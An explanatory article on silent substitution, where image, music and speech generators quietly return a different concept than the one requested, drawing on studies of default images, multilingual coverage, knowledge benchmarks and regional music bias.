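# Silent substitution when a generative model lacks a concept

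## What is silent substitution, and how do generators turn a request into an output?

Generative models produce images, sound or text, usually from a written request. Each model learns from a fixed collection of examples, but users can ask for anything. When a request names something the model has not learned, the result is usually silent substitution: the model returns a well-made output of something else without notifying the user.

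The official mascot of Expo 2025, the world's fair in Osaka, is Myaku-Myaku, which The Japan Times (2025) describes as a "multieyed, red-and-blue blob". The red parts stand for dividing cells and the blue parts for water, according to *Meet Myaku-Myaku*, a profile on Nippon.com. Nobody could work this out from the words "Osaka Expo mascot". *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of such requests called SearchGen-Bench, describes a leading image generator's response to a request for this mascot as "a polished, confident fabrication". Users will notice the fabrication at once if they already know Myaku-Myaku, but not if they asked in order to find out what it looks like.

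A *concept* is anything a request can name and an output can depict or contain, such as an object, person, style, genre, sound, accent, or word. A model *lacks* a concept if it cannot produce recognizable instances of it on request, whatever the cause. *Silent substitution* means delivering a different concept from the one requested without telling the user. If the same system had returned the same invented creature with a note that it had no reliable picture of the real mascot, the picture would be just as wrong, but the user would know, so the substitution would not be silent.

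"Whatever the cause" matters because the cause is often unclear. Wang and colleagues list the mascot under recent events and treat it as something that came after the models' training. But Japan's economy ministry, METI (2022), reports that the design was chosen on March 22, 2022, and that the name was announced at an event on July 18, a thousand days before the Expo opened. The training cutoff is therefore probably not the whole explanation for a generator released in 2025 or 2026. Pictures of the mascot may have been too few, or too poorly labeled, for the model to learn from them.

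The substitute is often a *neighbor*, a more common concept that the model treats as similar to the requested one, such as a generic cartoon animal in place of a particular mascot. It can also be a *default image*, which a generator returns for many unrelated prompts it does not recognize. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, a study of the image generator Midjourney, give the example of "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish of leftovers scavenged from garbage dumps. The prompt may yield a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

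### From request to output

Image, sound and text generators draw each output $x$ from a probability distribution that depends on the conditioning $c$, usually written $p(x|c)$. *Conditioning* is the information that steers a generator towards the requested output, in most cases an encoded version of the user's text. If $c$ encodes "a red apple on a table", $p(x|c)$ should be high for pictures of red apples on tables and close to zero for pictures of buses. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, until its distribution $p_\theta(x|c)$ resembles the distribution in the data, $p_{\text{data}}(x|c)$.

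When a prompt has no counterpart in the training data, the output has no training images to resemble. The model still samples from $p_\theta(x|c)$, a distribution over images, so it still produces an image. Simonen and colleagues note that text-to-image models always yield an output "by design", even when the prompt contains unknown terms.

Most current image generators reach that sample by diffusion or by a close relative, flow matching. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain diffusion as two processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process ruins a training image by degrees. At time $t$ the spoiled image is

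$$x_t = a_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix, so that by the end almost nothing but noise is left. A neural network receives the spoiled image, the time $t$ and the conditioning $c$, and learns to predict the noise. To generate, the system starts from pure noise and runs the other way: the network estimates the noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a clean image remains. Coarse structure settles early and detail comes later. Flow matching, as Feng et al. (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, describe it, draws a straight line between noise and data and trains the network to predict the velocity along that line.

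In Qwen-Image-2.0, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in May 2026 (Qwen, 2026), a model that handles both language and pictures turns the prompt into numerical features, which serve as $c$. A diffusion transformer then uses those features throughout as it removes noise in a compressed space, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. None of these three parts is designed to compare the finished picture with the request. The compression shrinks each side sixteenfold, so a square image of 1,024 pixels a side becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Many diffusion systems also apply *guidance*, a sampling technique that amplifies the prompt's effect on the output.

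Some image generators work differently. In *InfiHall-Bench*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) study Infinity, a visual autoregressive model. It builds an image from discrete units called tokens, which it predicts scale by scale, from coarse to fine. In the failures they inspected, once a wrong action or layout had settled at one scale, later scales tended to refine the mistake instead of correcting it.

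Sound generators fall into the same two broad families, those that predict tokens and those that remove noise, a division *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) describes for music. A sound token is an entry from a fixed table, and a codec is the network that converts a waveform into tokens and back. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, an open model from 2023. Its codec divides sound into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four tokens from tables of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough sketch of the frame, and the others correct it. MusicGen therefore predicts 200 tokens for every second of music, or 6,000 for a 30-second clip. Diffusion models, which remove noise, typically work on a compressed mel-spectrogram, according to *ACE-Step* (2025). A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along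 one axis and frequency along the other, so the procedure for images can also be used here.

Language models are the simplest case, because text splits readily into tokens. The model predicts the next token, appends it, and predicts again:

$$p(x|c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Each factor is the probability of token $x_i$ given the request and all the tokens before it. The tokens don't have to represent words. The song generator *Muse* (2026) adds audio codec tokens, drawn from a table of 16,384 entries, to a language model's vocabulary and predicts text and music in one sequence. Similarly, a *unified multimodal model* is a single model that both reads and writes text and images.

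An image-only generator cannot output the sentence "I don't know what that mascot looks like", as a language model can. Wang and colleagues write that these generators learn to always produce an image, so they have no way to indicate that they lack the knowledge for a faithful one.

### Abstention, disclosure and two kinds of uncertainty

A system can avoid silent substitution through abstention or disclosure. *Abstention* means producing no output of the requested kind because the system has no reliable or valid one to give. *Disclosure* means delivering an output and stating where it departs from the request or may be wrong.

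*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines abstention for models that produce both text and images. A response is a pair $(r, y)$, where $r$ is text and $y$ is either an image or the symbol $\bot$, for no image. The model abstains only if $r$ states that the request is infeasible and $y = \bot$. It has not abstained if it notes that a wall blocks the path but draws the path anyway, or if it returns the input image unchanged. The definition concerns impossible requests, but the same form can apply to a missing concept. The text would have to state that the model cannot render the concept, and the model would have to output no image.

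Research on text defines abstention more loosely. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes expressions of uncertainty. It also allows for partial abstention, which mixes declining with answering and comes close to disclosure. It does not count ignoring or reframing the question as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test for language models, likewise gives no credit for answering a question as written without adequate caveats. By both standards, silent substitution is a failure to abstain.

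Whether a model should abstain depends partly on where its uncertainty comes from. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned. In the paper's example, a model trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has no information about the face of Kishida Fumio, a former prime minister of Japan. Training on suitable photographs would fix this. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains even with perfect knowledge, for example because the prompt is vague. If someone types "fis" for "fish", the picture may show a fish or a fist, and no amount of training on photographs of either would settle which one the user meant.

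Franchi and colleagues call their account of epistemic uncertainty informal, and researchers still dispute how to define the term. Epistemic uncertainty differs from variety in the output. A generator that drew the same dark-suited stranger every time a user asked for Kishida would show almost no variety, even though it had learned nothing about his face.

Wang and colleagues come at ignorance from the practical side, with what they call the *knowledge boundary*: the line between what a particular generator can render unaided and what it needs outside references for. Let $Q$ measure the quality of an output. A piece of knowledge $k$ lies inside the boundary if looking it up barely helps, that is, if

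$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\text{with search for } k) - Q(\text{without})\right] < \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$, averaged over the prompts that need $k$. The boundary belongs to one generator and shifts when that generator gets more training. The formula has a wrinkle. A concept that the generator draws badly without references and equally badly with them also lands inside the boundary, so "inside" in the formal sense does not quite mean "known".

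### Five things that resemble silent substitution

Many disappointing outputs come from models that have the requested concept, sometimes because the prompt is vague. Kasaei and Rohban (2025) point out in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* that the prompt "a wedding cake" may always yield a tall, tiered, white one. The user left the design open, and the model filled in a typical choice. The model's wedding cakes vary far less than real ones, but the picture does show a wedding cake, so the model hasn't replaced the requested concept with another.

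A model can leave an object out of a crowded scene even when it draws that object easily on its own. For example, a prompt might ask for a kitchen with a kettle, a row of copper pans, a sleeping cat and a stepladder, and the image might lack the stepladder. Qiao and colleagues built their benchmark of 411 prompts around this sort of difficulty. Each prompt uses familiar objects and actions and combines about four kinds of requirement, such as the layout, the action and the parts of an object. They conclude that meeting several requirements at once is itself the hard part. Asking for the stepladder alone helps to tell this problem from a missing concept.

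Attributes can also end up on the wrong object, as when a request for a red cube and a blue ball produces a blue cube and a red ball. The model has both shapes and both colors but pairs them wrongly. Stronger generators do better at pairing them. On the color portion of T2I-CompBench, an established test of such combinations, Qiao and colleagues report scores of 0.630 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.921 for the largest Infinity model.

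Policy refusals differ in another way, because they are open and result from a rule rather than an inability. An image service may decline to draw a named politician in a sexual scene even though it can render the politician's face. *Know Your Limits* also counts refusals over potential harm as abstention, so a refusal rate based on that definition can mix models that cannot answer with models that are not allowed to.

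Impossible requests are the easiest to confuse with unknown concepts. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a picture contains one pond and the user asks the model to dry out "the third pond from the left". They call a request infeasible if no image could satisfy all its constraints, whichever model receives it. Some of their mazes are also infeasible, because one cell has been turned into a wall and no path connects the start to the end. A request for the Osaka mascot is feasible, since many correct pictures of it exist and any competent illustrator could draw another from a photograph.

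The two cases are most alike in what Shi and colleagues call premise rewriting, where the model's reasoning silently changes the task into one it can complete, such as drying the only pond in the picture. To the user this looks much like silent substitution, but the remedies may have little in common. A model has to check the request against the picture to catch the missing pond, whereas to catch the missing mascot it would need some indication of what it never learned, which the prompt does not contain.

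Developers sort failures along similar lines because each kind needs a different repair. Qwen's pipeline separates bad outputs into three types. It sends misread prompts to a tool that rewrites them, and it addresses alignment problems with further reinforcement learning. The third type, missing knowledge, is the only one that involves a concept the model lacks. For these failures, the system searches the data to check whether examples of that category are scarce, then assembles more.

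### Is silent substitution a hallucination?

The everyday word for all of this is hallucination, but researchers disagree on what it means for images. Kasaei and Rohban propose reserving it for bias-driven deviations, which are objects, attributes or relations that a model adds beyond the prompt because of its priors. One of their examples is a request for a bowl of apples that produces oranges as well. They distinguish these deviations from alignment errors, such as leaving out a requested object. Qiao and colleagues define hallucination in almost the opposite way, as any content that contradicts or omits an explicit requirement. Their definition includes the missing stepladder, but it includes the extra oranges only if the prompt ruled them out.

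The false mascot fits neither scheme well. Kasaei and Rohban's formal condition for object hallucination is that the picture contains a set of objects that shares no members with the set the prompt specifies. The invented creature meets this condition. But it replaces Myaku-Myaku, whose absence counts as an alignment error, so a single event falls under two headings. Qiao and colleagues' definition would count it once, together with the stepladder. Neither definition depends on whether the model has the concept or whether the user learns of the swap.

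Another difficulty with the bias-driven definition is that it treats any attribute the prompt does not imply as hallucinated. A picture of a doctor has to show some person in some clothes, so, read literally, the definition counts every picture of a doctor as a hallucination. Kasaei and Rohban's examples mostly concern what a model produces *consistently*, such as doctors who keep coming out as men in white coats, which suggests they mean a pattern across many pictures. Read that way, the proposal describes well how models fill in vague requests. It probably also partly describes how they handle requests for unknown concepts, since a neighbor is by definition a more common concept than the one the user asked for.

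## What do image generators show when they lack the concept?

The image depends a good deal on how much of the prompt the generator recognizes. Simonen and colleagues studied the extreme case by writing 130 prompts in which Midjourney probably recognizes very little: 20 rare or invented names (such as "Shelan Creswell"), 20 corrupted words ("Greagoft"), 20 web addresses, 20 words each from Finnish and Tagalog, 20 syllables or abbreviations ("bcd"), and 10 glitch tokens, which are odd strings that cause erratic behavior in language models. They favored prompts that were absent or scarce in a searchable set of 5.8 billion image-caption pairs, which is only a proxy because Midjourney's own training data is unknown.

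The researchers ran each prompt once in Midjourney version 6.1. They set the style settings to zero and used the same seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which generation starts, for every prompt. Midjourney returns four images per prompt, so this produced 520. Two of the researchers sorted the images by eye and found ten recurring default images. The most recognizable, which they named Lady-Birdhead, is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Human figures, birds, clouds, trees and flowers recur across the ten, sometimes fused into strange creatures. One prompt could produce several default images, and many prompts could produce the same one.

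Not all of the 130 prompts name a missing concept. No correct picture of "Aranoak Iarnin" exists, so a portrait of a stranger is a reasonable response. But "Hevonen" is Finnish for "horse", so a picture of a woman with a bird on her head would clearly be a substitution.

Simonen and colleagues then varied the conditions in five small follow-up experiments. Changing the seed gave a different default image for the same prompt, and the two images shared only some motifs. Much of the sameness in the main experiment therefore comes from starting every prompt with the same noise, but not all of it, since some images still looked alike when both the seed and the prompt differed. Adding a style, such as "in the style of cubism" after "kinkku" (ham), changed the look but not the motif. Joining two unknown prompts still gave default images, but joining all 20 from a set rarely produced any of the original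 ten. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar defaults, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with related motifs.

The remaining experiment probably matters most for ordinary users. When Simonen and colleagues put an unknown term in a longer prompt with familiar words, the picture matched the familiar words and the default image disappeared. So someone who uses one unknown word in a detailed request will usually get a sensible picture of everything else they asked for, which is much harder to recognize as a failure than Lady-Birdhead.

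### Default images in ordinary use

Simonen and colleagues collected 6.3 million prompts from Midjourney's Discord channels to see whether default images occur outside the laboratory. After they removed duplicate prompts and those longer than 25 characters, 189,432 prompts from July 2022 to March 2025 remained, with 757,728 images.

They converted every image to a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space where related items lie close together. They then grouped images that were very close (a cosine distance of at most 0.1) and kept groups of three or more. Most such groups are unremarkable, since many people ask for dragons and get dragons. Two filters removed these. The first looks for shared words. If a group has $M$ prompts, and $\text{freq}(w)$ of them contain the word $w$, the overlap is

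$$L = \max_w \frac{\text{freq}(w)}{M}$$

and the researchers discarded the group if $L \geq 0.5$. This doesn't catch pairs like "dog" and "labrador", so the second filter used a language model to score how similar the prompts were in meaning. Groups with an average similarity above 0.3 also went.

The filters left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, or about 4.8% of the total. The median group had five images and the largest had 100. Typical motifs were portraits, intricate cityscapes, a town on a floating island, and a person walking up an endless staircase or road.

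Simonen and colleagues warn against reading 4.8% as the prevalence of default images on Midjourney, and the figure could be too high or too low. Short prompts are the most likely to trigger defaults, so the share among all prompts is presumably lower. Some of the grouped prompts are also abstract phrases or paradoxes, which have no standard appearance for a model to learn. The language model behind the second filter works best in English, but the researchers' software identified only 47% of the prompts as English, so two requests for the same thing in different languages might pass the filter. The figure could also be too low because ordinary users get random seeds, which scatter the defaults and make them harder to find. None of the ten images from the manual experiment turned up in the collected data. The method also misses neighbors, because a picture of the wrong fish doesn't recur across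 unrelated prompts.

The paper ends with eight postulates about default images:

- Unknown inputs trigger them.
- Each model version has its own set.
- They are rare overall but common for unknown inputs.
- Vague prompts make them more likely.
- Creative prompts that depart from the usual also make them more likely.
- They become rarer as models improve.
- Style words alter them without removing the underlying motif.
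- One prompt can produce several.

The experiments support the postulates about versions, style words and several defaults per prompt fairly directly. The postulate about improvement is closer to a forecast, because the collected images run from version 1 to version 6.1 but the paper gives no rate for each version. The study covers only Midjourney, a closed system that may rewrite prompts before generating, so the defaults could partly come from the product rather than the model.

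### Do users notice?

Simonen and colleagues also asked 48 people recruited online to look at four pictures, each shown with a prompt, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. For two of the pictures, the displayed prompt differed slightly from the one used to generate the image. One displayed prompt described a woman in a white dress "with a black raven on top of her head", but the researchers had generated the picture with "Greagoft" in place of "raven".

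| Picture | Mean satisfaction (1–7) |
|---|---|
| "Raven" secretly replaced, subtle change | 4.9 |
| "Leaves and flowers" secretly replaced, noticeable change | 2.6 |
| Prompt unchanged | 4.6 |
| Default image for an unknown prompt | 2.4 |

Participants were at least as satisfied with the image that lacked a raven as with the one that matched its prompt. The researchers comment that the image without the raven looked almost as if one could be there. The odds of being satisfied were about eleven times higher for the subtle change than for the noticeable one, and about sixteen times higher for the matching image than for the default image. Both differences were statistically significant.

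This is the most direct evidence on how people react to a silent substitution, but it is limited. Each condition had only one picture, so some of the difference may come from how attractive each picture was. Participants rated their satisfaction but were not asked whether anything was missing. They also all knew what a raven looks like, so the ratings probably understate the problem for unfamiliar concepts.

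### The same concept in another language

Whether a generator has a concept can depend on the language of the request, as with words like "hevonen". Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, measured this for an earlier generation of systems. They put 193 everyday nouns in seven languages (English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian) into prompts meaning "a photograph of ..." and generated ten images per word with each of nine models.

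Their main score compares the images for a word in the test language with the images for the same word in the model's main training language, usually English:

$$X_c = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{sim}\left(F(I_i^{\text{test}}),\, F(I_j^{\text{source}})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images per word, $F$ uses CLIP to turn an image into a vector, and sim is the cosine similarity. The score is high if the Japanese word for "dog" yields images like those for the English word. For English, the formula compares the images with one another, so a model that consistently drew cats for "dog" would also score high. Saxon and Wang therefore added a second score, which compares each image with the English word.

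DALL-E Mega averaged 0.81 in English, 0.65 in Spanish, 0.32 in Japanese and 0.28 in Hebrew. For "dog", it scored 0.75 in English and 0.30 in Japanese. CogView 2, which was trained on Chinese, scored higher in Chinese (0.62) than in English (0.37). So these models could often draw the thing but failed to connect it to the word for it in some languages.

Saxon and Wang also describe what appeared instead:

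- *Non-specific failures* are a jumble. DALL-E 2 answered the English word "prince" with portraits, toys and dogs. Saxon and Wang partly blame their own word list here, since "prince" is ambiguous.
- *Specific collisions* map the word to some other particular concept. In the smaller DALL-E models, the Japanese for "dog" consistently gave people, and the Japanese for "airplane" gave green landscapes.
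- *Generic collisions* give much the same picture whatever the word. Several models answered Hebrew prompts with desert or Mediterranean scenery, whether the word meant "dog", "airplane" or "face".

Generic collisions are essentially default images, found in other systems three years before the Midjourney study. They differ only in that the scenery looks vaguely Israeli, which suggests that the model had learned something about the language but not the word. Specific collisions show that a substitute need not be similar to the concept it replaces. A landscape and an airplane, for example, are not similar in any way that would help a user guess what went wrong.

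Saxon and Wang found that models that failed on a word by itself also left it out of the image when it appeared in a longer prompt. They tested two invented scenes, one of them "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", in three languages and three models. Two scenes are a small sample, but the result is consistent with Midjourney's omission of unknown terms from longer prompts.

Newer systems trained on several languages have narrowed this gap. *NeoBabel* (2025) describes a generator, trained on 124 million multilingual text-image pairs, that handles English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian and performs on par with leading models in English. But most generators still do not advertise support for languages other than English, according to *SoS* (2026), which tested seven models with prompts in 13 languages besides English.

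### How much do scores fall when a request needs unusual knowledge?

Finnish nouns and nonsense words are convenient for experiments, but most users ask for characters, places, symbols and events. SearchGen-Bench is closer to these everyday requests. Wang and colleagues started from 20,840 prompts on a commercial image platform (10,840 according to their appendix) and sorted the failures into twelve categories. They also extracted 31,537 requested entities, 93% of which appeared in only one prompt.

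The test prompts are synthetic. A language model picked a piece of knowledge that generators were likely to lack, and the prompt was built around it with templates and rewriting. Each prompt has its own checklist. One prompt asks for Yang Chaoyue, a Chinese celebrity, on a 1970s rural field ridge with a long-handled hoe. Its checklist covers whether the person is recognizable, whether the clothes suit a commune worker of the period, whether the hoe has the traditional form, and whether the image has earth tones and film grain. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores the checklist and eight other components, and the average becomes a score out of 100. On 500 images, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings.

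The benchmark has 100 "no-search" prompts, which generators should manage unaided, and 651 "search-intensive" ones, which require outside knowledge. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the no-search prompts and the second for the search-intensive ones.

| Generator | Overall | Checklist | Image quality | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel (open) | 49.3 → 21.5 | 52.3 → 18.2 | 58.0 → 30.5 | 18.4 → 2.5 |
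| Flux.2-Klein-4B (open) | 51.0 → 24.1 | 54.7 → 19.8 | 61.3 → 37.2 | 13.2 → 4.2 |
| Flux.2-Klein-9B (open) | 57.8 → 26.7 | 63.8 → 24.2 | 63.8 → 36.8 | 31.3 → 7.2 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 67.4 → 27.9 | 74.8 → 24.8 | 68.3 → 40.1 | 63.0 → 8.7 |
| Qwen-Image-2 (commercial) | 70.7 → 31.6 | 78.7 → 28.5 | 70.2 → 42.2 | 71.7 → 12.7 |
| SeedDream-4.0 (commercial) | 67.9 → 45.9 | 74.9 → 44.2 | 69.5 → 57.0 | 71.1 → 35.9 |
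| Nano Banana (commercial) | 63.1 → 44.1 | 71.1 → 41.0 | 66.3 → 57.1 | 42.8 → 28.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (commercial) | 75.0 → 65.3 | 82.8 → 64.4 | 71.5 → 71.4 | 85.9 → 65.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 (commercial) | 71.1 → 71.0 | 78.6 → 71.2 | 69.0 → 75.1 | 67.7 → 75.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the open models fail because they lack knowledge, and that their rendering ability is intact. The first claim is probably largely right, but these scores don't establish it, and they contradict the second.

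One problem is that Wang and colleagues chose the no-search prompts because generators do well on them, so scores are bound to fall somewhat when the same generators are tested on prompts chosen for being hard. The appendix refers to "Qwen-Image's *NoSearch* stratum", which suggests that the choice may have relied on that model in particular. If so, that would help explain why Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2 have the largest falls, at 39 to 40 points, while the other three open models fall by 27 to 31.

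Rendering also gets much worse. Qwen-Image's scores fall by 28 points for image quality, 50 for the checklist and 54 for text rendering, its largest fall. The components that are supposed to be independent of knowledge fall by 35 points on average, compared with 45 for those that depend on it. The search-intensive set includes infographics, posters and screenshots, which are hard to draw even when the model has all the facts. The judge may also lower an image's quality score when its content is wrong. A fairer test would use matched pairs with the same scene and style, and swap only the rare concept for a familiar one.

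The explanation for the commercial systems is even less certain. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drops in GPT-Image-2's and Nano Banana Pro's scores to built-in search, but they concede in their appendix that public documentation does not show whether most of the commercial services they tested, including Nano Banana Pro, use retrieval. Commercial systems also don't always do well. Qwen-Image-2's score drops as much as those of the open models, and Imagen 3 Fast, which they tested only on the search-intensive set, scores 14.1, the lowest of all.

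The comparison between systems on identical prompts is still valid. GPT-Image-2 and Qwen-Image are four points apart on the no-search prompts and 43 apart on the others, so generators can satisfy the harder requests, but some mostly don't. Giving the open models retrieved references also raised their scores on these harder prompts, which is better evidence that missing knowledge is part of the cause.

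*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids one of these problems by scoring knowledge and image quality separately. In its open-ended test, human raters lower the quality score only for visible defects, such as blurring or distorted structure, and not for factual errors alone. A second test has 1,622 prompts on 240 narrow points of knowledge, and an image passes only if it meets every requirement. Much of this knowledge concerns rules, such as how a convex lens bends light, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model lacks a concept. The judge model also misses some failures, as it caught about 80% of the errors that people had marked on this second test.

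GPT-Image-2 is no longer OpenAI's newest image model. *GenOlympiad* (2026) cites GPT-Image-2.5, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The low scores for open models in particular are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

### Near misses

A score of 28 gives little information about what was in the picture. Tests on narrow subjects are more useful for this, and many include descriptions of images that are close to the request.

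Species are the clearest example. *TreeAdapter* (Sun, Duan and Chen, 2026) reports that general image generators do significantly worse on rare species because they miss subtle details. *TaxaDiffusion* (2025) found that the models it compared against failed to produce the correct species and were less accurate on fin structure, body shape and pattern. These errors are within the right broad group of animals, so most people would accept a picture that a biologist would reject.

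Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues (2025), in *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?*, tried to measure this kind of substitution. They tested 11 generators and an image-retrieval system on concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. One of their scores, specificity, is meant to measure whether an image fits the requested concept better than its sibling concepts, for example a husky better than other working dogs. Human raters preferred FLUX's images overall, but Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older and smaller model, had the best average specificity. So the images people like best are not necessarily the ones that best distinguish the requested concept from similar ones. I would not put much weight on the exact ranking, though, because specificity relies on CLIP, which may also lack rare concepts.

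Cultural requests produce a wider range of errors:

- *RusCode* (2025), a test of Russian cultural concepts, found that large popular models tended to distort the requested thing or show an international equivalent. They did not usually replace it with something from another specific culture.
- *Back to the Communities* (2025) did find recurring confusion between countries. Its Nigerian evaluators said that none of the breakfast images met their expectations, and one of them noted that none showed "a typical Igbo breakfast". Across the study, images often had nothing obviously wrong with them and still seemed "kind of off".
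- *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) used names from Tamil and Malayalam spelled in Roman letters. With basic prompts such as "a photo of a Chundan Vallam" (a long racing boat from Kerala), many images had very little to do with the object.

The last case looks more like the Midjourney experiment than like the Igbo breakfast, and the wording of the prompts may explain why. The breakfast prompt contains a familiar word, but a generator that hasn't learned the name "Chundan Vallam" has almost nothing to work from. If this is right, a system that rewrites the prompt to say that a Chundan Vallam is a boat would produce the wrong kind of boat instead of an unrelated picture. That would be more useful to the user, but the mistake would be harder to spot.

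### How common is each outcome?

An image generator that lacks a concept may show something closely related, an unrelated picture (sometimes a recurring default), a blend or distortion of the requested thing, or the rest of the prompt with the unknown part left out. The relative frequency of these outcomes is unknown. Simonen and colleagues looked only for default images, Saxon and Wang described types of failure without counting them, and Wang and colleagues scored how wrong the images were without sorting them by what they showed.

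I suspect that neighbors and omissions are much more common than default images in everyday use, because most prompts contain several words that the model recognizes. Defaults also occur outside Midjourney. *FineGRAIN* (2025), which catalogs 27 kinds of failure in six generators, describes similar, non-specific images in response to complex abstract concepts.

The evidence on how consistently a generator fails is somewhat better. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five systems on 30 prompts about architectural styles, elements and building types, with four images per prompt. About 42% of the images were accurate, and no system exceeded 52%. If each image had an independent 42% chance of being right, all four would be right about 3% of the time and all four wrong about 11% of the time. In fact, all four were right 31% of the time and all four wrong 42% of the time. A system therefore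 usually got a given prompt right every time or wrong every time, and a user who got four wrong images would probably have gained little by asking for four more.

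## What do music, sound and speech generators produce instead?

Generators of music, sound effects and speech also replace concepts they lack, but there is less evidence than for images, and it is harder to interpret. Judging a generated ghazal, a type of sung poem from South Asia, takes someone who knows the form, while almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a horse. Researchers have mostly measured music with statistics over thousands of tracks, and they have tested speech largely by asking listeners. They have barely studied substitution in sound effects.

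### Music from 79 countries

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) built GlobalDISCO, a dataset for comparing music generators across the world. They gathered profiles of about 9,300 artists, 10 to 374 from each of 79 countries, from Wikipedia and MusicBrainz, a public music database. Gemini, a language model, turned each profile into lyrics and a short description of the artist's style. For one Turkish band, the description begins "turkish folk music, sufi music, arabesque music, anatolian rock, pop/rock".

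The commercial generators Suno (version 4), Udio (1.5 Allegro), Mureka (6) and Riffusion (FUZZ 0.8) then produced 73,792 tracks from these prompts. The researchers compared these tracks with 92,859 real ones by the same artists.

They made the comparison with embedding models, which turn each track into a list of numbers, as CLIP does for images. A set of tracks then becomes a cloud of points. *Fréchet audio distance* (FAD) reduces each cloud to its center $\mu$ and its spread $\Sigma$, and measures how much these differ between real ($r$) and generated ($g$) music:

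$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

This works best if the clouds have a simple bell shape. *Kernel audio distance* doesn't require that shape because it compares tracks in pairs. It is low if real and generated tracks resemble each other about as much as tracks within each set do. Lower scores are better on both measures.

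The table shows average kernel distances by region for one of the three embedding models.

| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Latin America | 10.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
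| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The output of all four generators is much further from the real music of Sub-Saharan Africa than from that of Northern America. A region's wealth or the size of its music industry doesn't fully explain the pattern. Riffusion does almost as badly on Eastern Asia, which has some of the world's largest music markets, as on Sub-Saharan Africa. Among genres, K-pop and southern hip hop score close to mainstream styles, while soukous (dance music from Central Africa) and Australian pub rock score much worse.

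To find out what the off-target tracks resembled instead, Solak and colleagues also measured how far the generated tracks in the six worst-scoring regional genres were from real pop and rock. For five of the six, Mureka's tracks were closer to pop and rock than to real recordings of the requested genre. Suno's opera and ghazal tracks were closer to real pop than to real opera and ghazal.

This looks like substitution by a neighbor, but some of the closeness may come from the prompts. The description of the Turkish band includes pop/rock as well as folk and Sufi music, so a generator that leaned towards pop would partly be following the prompt. Sample size could also contribute, because Fréchet distance tends to be too high when one of the sets is small, and the dataset has far fewer recordings of a regional genre than of pop. Generated ghazals could therefore seem further from real ghazals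 than they are. Kernel distance largely avoids this problem, but the published comparison averages the two measures.

A distance between sets of tracks also shows only a limited amount about any single track. Suppose Suno is asked for 100 ghazals. If half the results were faultless and half were ordinary pop ballads, the distance might be about the same as if all 100 were ghazals with a pop beat. In the first case half the users would get a substitute, while in the second every user would get a distorted ghazal. Solak and colleagues had people listen to some tracks, but published only examples chosen because the music was closer to a mainstream style than to the artist's own. Such tracks exist, but nobody knows how common they are. The systems have also changed since then, and *From Prompting to Describing* (2026) lists Suno's version as 5.5 in April 2026.

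### Gaps in the training data

Companies such as Suno and Udio don't disclose what they train on, so the best evidence on coverage comes from research datasets. In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) reviewed 152 papers that introduced music datasets totalling more than a million hours. They found 6,128 hours of European music, 2,818 of East Asian, 589 of South Asian and 28 of African. They put the Global South's share at 14.6%.

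That percentage is uncertain. The regional figures add up to only about 11,500 hours, or roughly 1% of the total, presumably because most datasets do not record where their music comes from. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) quotes a share of 5.7% from a related analysis, also of 152 dataset papers. Both figures are low for regions where most people live, but I would not treat either as precise.

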